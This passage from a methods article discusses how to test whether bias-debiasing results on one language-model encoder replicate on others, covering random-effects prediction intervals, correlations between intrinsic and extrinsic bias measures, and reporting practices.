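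In a simulation with 100 tests, many of them correlated, and no real effects, the Fisher version wrongly found at least one effect in 23.4% of runs, compared with 4.6% for the version in the table and 94.3% for plain counting. On real data from a sentiment task with 12 combinations of training and test domains, plain counting gives a newer algorithm ten wins, but the test supports only six.

Claiming an effect on two encoders requires a p-value below 0.05 on each. In Orgad and Belinkov's comparison of BERT and DeBERTa, scrubbing meets this standard for the TPR correlation, but INLP doesn't.

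The test covers only the encoders in the experiment, so showing that a result holds on at least three of five does not establish whether it holds on a sixth. Dror and colleagues also consider the method most useful for datasets that really differ from each other. By the same reasoning, counting RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large as two encoders adds little evidence.

### Predicting the effect on a new encoder

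A claim about encoders in general needs an estimate of how much the effect varies between them. Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine clinical trials, and they often use a random-effects model. Applied to encoders, it is

$$\hat{\theta}_i \sim N(\theta_i, \sigma_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\theta, \tau^2)$$

The measured effect on encoder *i* is its true effect *θ*ᵢ plus an error with standard deviation *σ*ᵢ, caused by things like the choice of fine-tuning seeds. The true effects vary around an average *θ* with standard deviation *τ*. A model that instead gives each encoder its own fixed effect can't make predictions for new groups (here, encoders), as *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* points out.

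The random-effects model yields a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true effect on a new encoder. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, give the usual formula for *k* studies, or here *k* encoders:

$$\hat{\theta} \pm t_{k-2} \sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + \text{SE}(\hat{\theta})^2}$$

Suppose that debiasing lowers the sum of TPR gaps by 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on four encoders, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average reduction is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.88, so the method clearly works on average. But the estimate of *τ* is 0.18 and, with four encoders, the multiplier *t* is 4.30. The prediction interval therefore runs from −0.35 to 1.45, which means that debiasing could make the bias worse on the next encoder.

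The interval depends heavily on the number of encoders, even if the average and the spread stay the same:

| Encoders | Multiplier | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Undefined | None |
| 3 | 12.71 | −2.23 to 3.33 |
| 4 | 4.30 | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| 5 | 3.18 | −0.10 to 1.20 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.10 to 1.00 |

With two encoders, the formula has zero degrees of freedom and gives no interval, and with three the interval is too wide to be useful.

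The intervals can also be too narrow. Partlett and Riley simulated studies of equal size. When the true effects varied much more than the measurement errors, intervals based on five or more studies contained the new effect about 95% of the time, as they should. When the two varied equally, the intervals contained it 93% of the time with five studies and 88% with ten.

Even if a method for computing prediction intervals achieves 95% coverage on average, a single published interval may not contain the true debiasing effects for 95% of all encoders. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that with few studies, an interval is very likely to cover almost the whole distribution of true effects, but the remaining intervals cover much less of it.

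*τ* is hard to estimate from only a few encoders. With fewer than five groups, its estimate may collapse to zero, and the model then treats all encoders as identical. However, Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated ecological data and found that having few groups did not strongly affect estimates of average effects. Three or four encoders can therefore support a rough statement about the average effect, but hardly a prediction for the next encoder.

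The model also assumes that the encoders are independent draws from one population. If all of them descend from BERT, the interval applies at best to other descendants of BERT.

### Do intrinsic measures predict which model is more biased?

Some studies instead use many models to test whether an intrinsic measure can predict which models will be more biased on a task. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. For each measure, it defined a model's bias as the variance of the model's scores across groups of people.

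One of their intrinsic measures was CEAT. Another, which Cao and colleagues call ILPS, is based on how much naming a group raises the probability of words such as "happy". These are the correlations with extrinsic bias for gender:

| Extrinsic measure | Models | CEAT | ILPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives in toxicity detection | 19 | −0.12 | 0.26 |
| False positives in hate speech detection | 19 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
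| Toxicity of generated text | 12 | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | 12 | −0.03 | 0.54 |

Four of the eight values are negative, whereas all eight would be clearly positive if the intrinsic measures were good predictors. StereoSet did no better, correlating at −0.32 with stereotypes in generated text.

The study shows that these measures can't be relied on to choose a model, but it doesn't show that intrinsic and extrinsic bias are unrelated. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, and accounting for the models' shared ancestry would widen that range.

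Part of the disagreement arose because the measures captured different things. CEAT compared groups by their association with pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced these with toxic and non-toxic words, CEAT's correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but it stayed below 0.2 for the two detection tasks.

Extrinsic scores also depend on settings unrelated to the pretrained model's associations. On five prompts, raising GPT-2's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes its word choices more random, increased the share of text classified as negative from 4.6% to 15.6%.

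*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) found that even intrinsic measures often disagree with each other. One reason is that many of them place words in supposedly neutral sentences. On BERT-base, results from different sentences were sometimes only weakly correlated, even for pairs as similar as "There is the ..." and "The ... is there". Results were more consistent across sentences when measured on the word's own vector than on the CLS vector.

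One study compared whole measures across models and found no tangible evidence that intrinsic bias is related to extrinsic bias. It used only five models, four versions of BERT plus RoBERTa, and with one score per model, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant. The study recommends avoiding vector-based measures and testing for bias on the task itself. A replication should use exactly the same measure on both encoders, including the sentence templates, because changing the template alone can change the result.

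### Correlations across models and within one model

In the RoBERTa study, compression was related to extrinsic bias among differently debiased versions of one encoder. That relationship need not hold between encoders, so these findings do not necessarily contradict the study.

Suppose encoder A has a compression of 4 and a sum of TPR gaps of 2.0, while encoder B has a compression of 8 and a sum of 1.8. Debiasing lowers compression by 2 and the sum by 0.6 on both. Within each encoder, lower compression goes with less bias. But someone who chose between the original encoders by compression would pick A, which is more biased.

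A third type of study correlates the biases for different occupations within one model. Each type answers a different question:

| Data points | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased and ordinary versions of one encoder | When debiasing changes the intrinsic measure, does bias on the task change too? | Orgad and colleagues |
| Different pretrained models | Can the intrinsic measure predict which model will be more biased? | Cao and colleagues |
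| Occupations within one model | Do the same occupations remain stereotyped after the model is adapted to a task? | *Bias after Prompting* |

Cao and colleagues also didn't measure compression, so their results don't show whether it would predict differences between models better than CEAT did. Testing this would require the same kind of study, but one that measures compression on many encoders.

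### Do encoder findings hold for generative models?

Earlier work largely found that bias in pretrained encoders didn't predict bias after fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* argues that this conclusion doesn't carry over to generative models adapted by prompting. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues tested four generative models, including Llama 3 in two sizes, on WinoBias, first without a task prompt and then with one. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the sentence contained a male pronoun rather than a female one. In every model, the occupation biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher.

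The type of model, the adaptation method, the measure and the data points all changed at once, so this does not directly test the encoder finding. A high correlation is also less surprising here than after fine-tuning, because prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged and both measurements used the same sentences.

The correlation can be high even when the strength of the bias changes. In the larger Llama model, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a prompt, but the correlation stayed high because the same occupations remained the most stereotyped.

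Arzaghi and colleagues come closer to the design of the RoBERTa study because they debias models and then test them on a task. Their training evens out the probabilities of "women" and "men" while keeping the model's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the original. Decisions on the task were then fairer in most settings, without further debiasing for the task.

That agrees with the RoBERTa result for scrubbing, where much of the improvement remained after retraining. But the debiasing methods and tasks differ too much for either result to count as a replication of the other.

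A direct test would apply the same debiasing method and the same retraining test to an encoder and a decoder otherwise built with the same recipe. The Ettin pairs from Weller and colleagues are suitable, but none of these studies has used them this way. Until someone runs this test, an encoder result is only a reason to try the experiment on a generative model.

### Replicating on a small budget

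Few research groups have the computing resources to test ten encoders properly. Weller and colleagues used about 300 days of computing time on H100 chips for the largest DeBERTa without finishing their search for good settings. Base-sized encoders need far less computing time, but each one still needs its own tuning and baselines.

Testing a debiasing method on a second encoder is much better than testing it on only one, because the second can reveal a failure that did not appear on the first, such as INLP's unreliability on DeBERTa. A method that works on only one encoder could still help many people if that encoder is widely used. BERT-base, for example, had 90 million downloads in March 2025 alone.

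How to spend a fixed budget depends on the claim. Suppose that the effect varies between encoders with a standard deviation of 0.18, as in the example above, and between fine-tuning seeds with one of 0.3. With 20 seeds to distribute, the standard errors are:

| Design | Average effect over encoders | Effect on one encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 encoders, 10 seeds each | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 10 encoders, 2 seeds each | 0.09 | 0.21 |

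Testing many encoders supports a general claim better than running many seeds, which is more useful for claims about particular encoders. The calculation leaves out the effort of tuning each encoder, which is a reason to use fewer of them.

A small replication is a problem when it is described vaguely. When Orgad and colleagues write "consistent with the RoBERTa model trends", a reader can't tell whether they mean the sign, size or ranking of the effects, or how different the results would have to be to count as inconsistent. Finding no significant differences wouldn't justify the phrase either, since small experiments often miss real differences.

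One more sentence could make this more precise, for example, "On DeBERTa, as on RoBERTa, compression accounted for more of the variation in most bias metrics after retraining, but the average R² was 0.12 instead of 0.27." This claim is smaller, but readers can check it and compare it with results from a third encoder.

### What to report

A paper that repeats a debiasing experiment on several encoders should report:

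- the change in bias on each encoder, with a confidence interval, as well as any average or ranking
- each encoder's bias and accuracy before debiasing and, if the study uses compression, the value for an untrained copy
- how many pretraining, fine-tuning and probe seeds the experiment used, and which of these the intervals take into account
- every encoder that the researchers tried, including those on which training or debiasing failed
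- the exact claim they tested again, such as "subsampling lowers the sum of TPR gaps more than scrubbing does", and whether its sign, size, significance, ranking or explanation carried over
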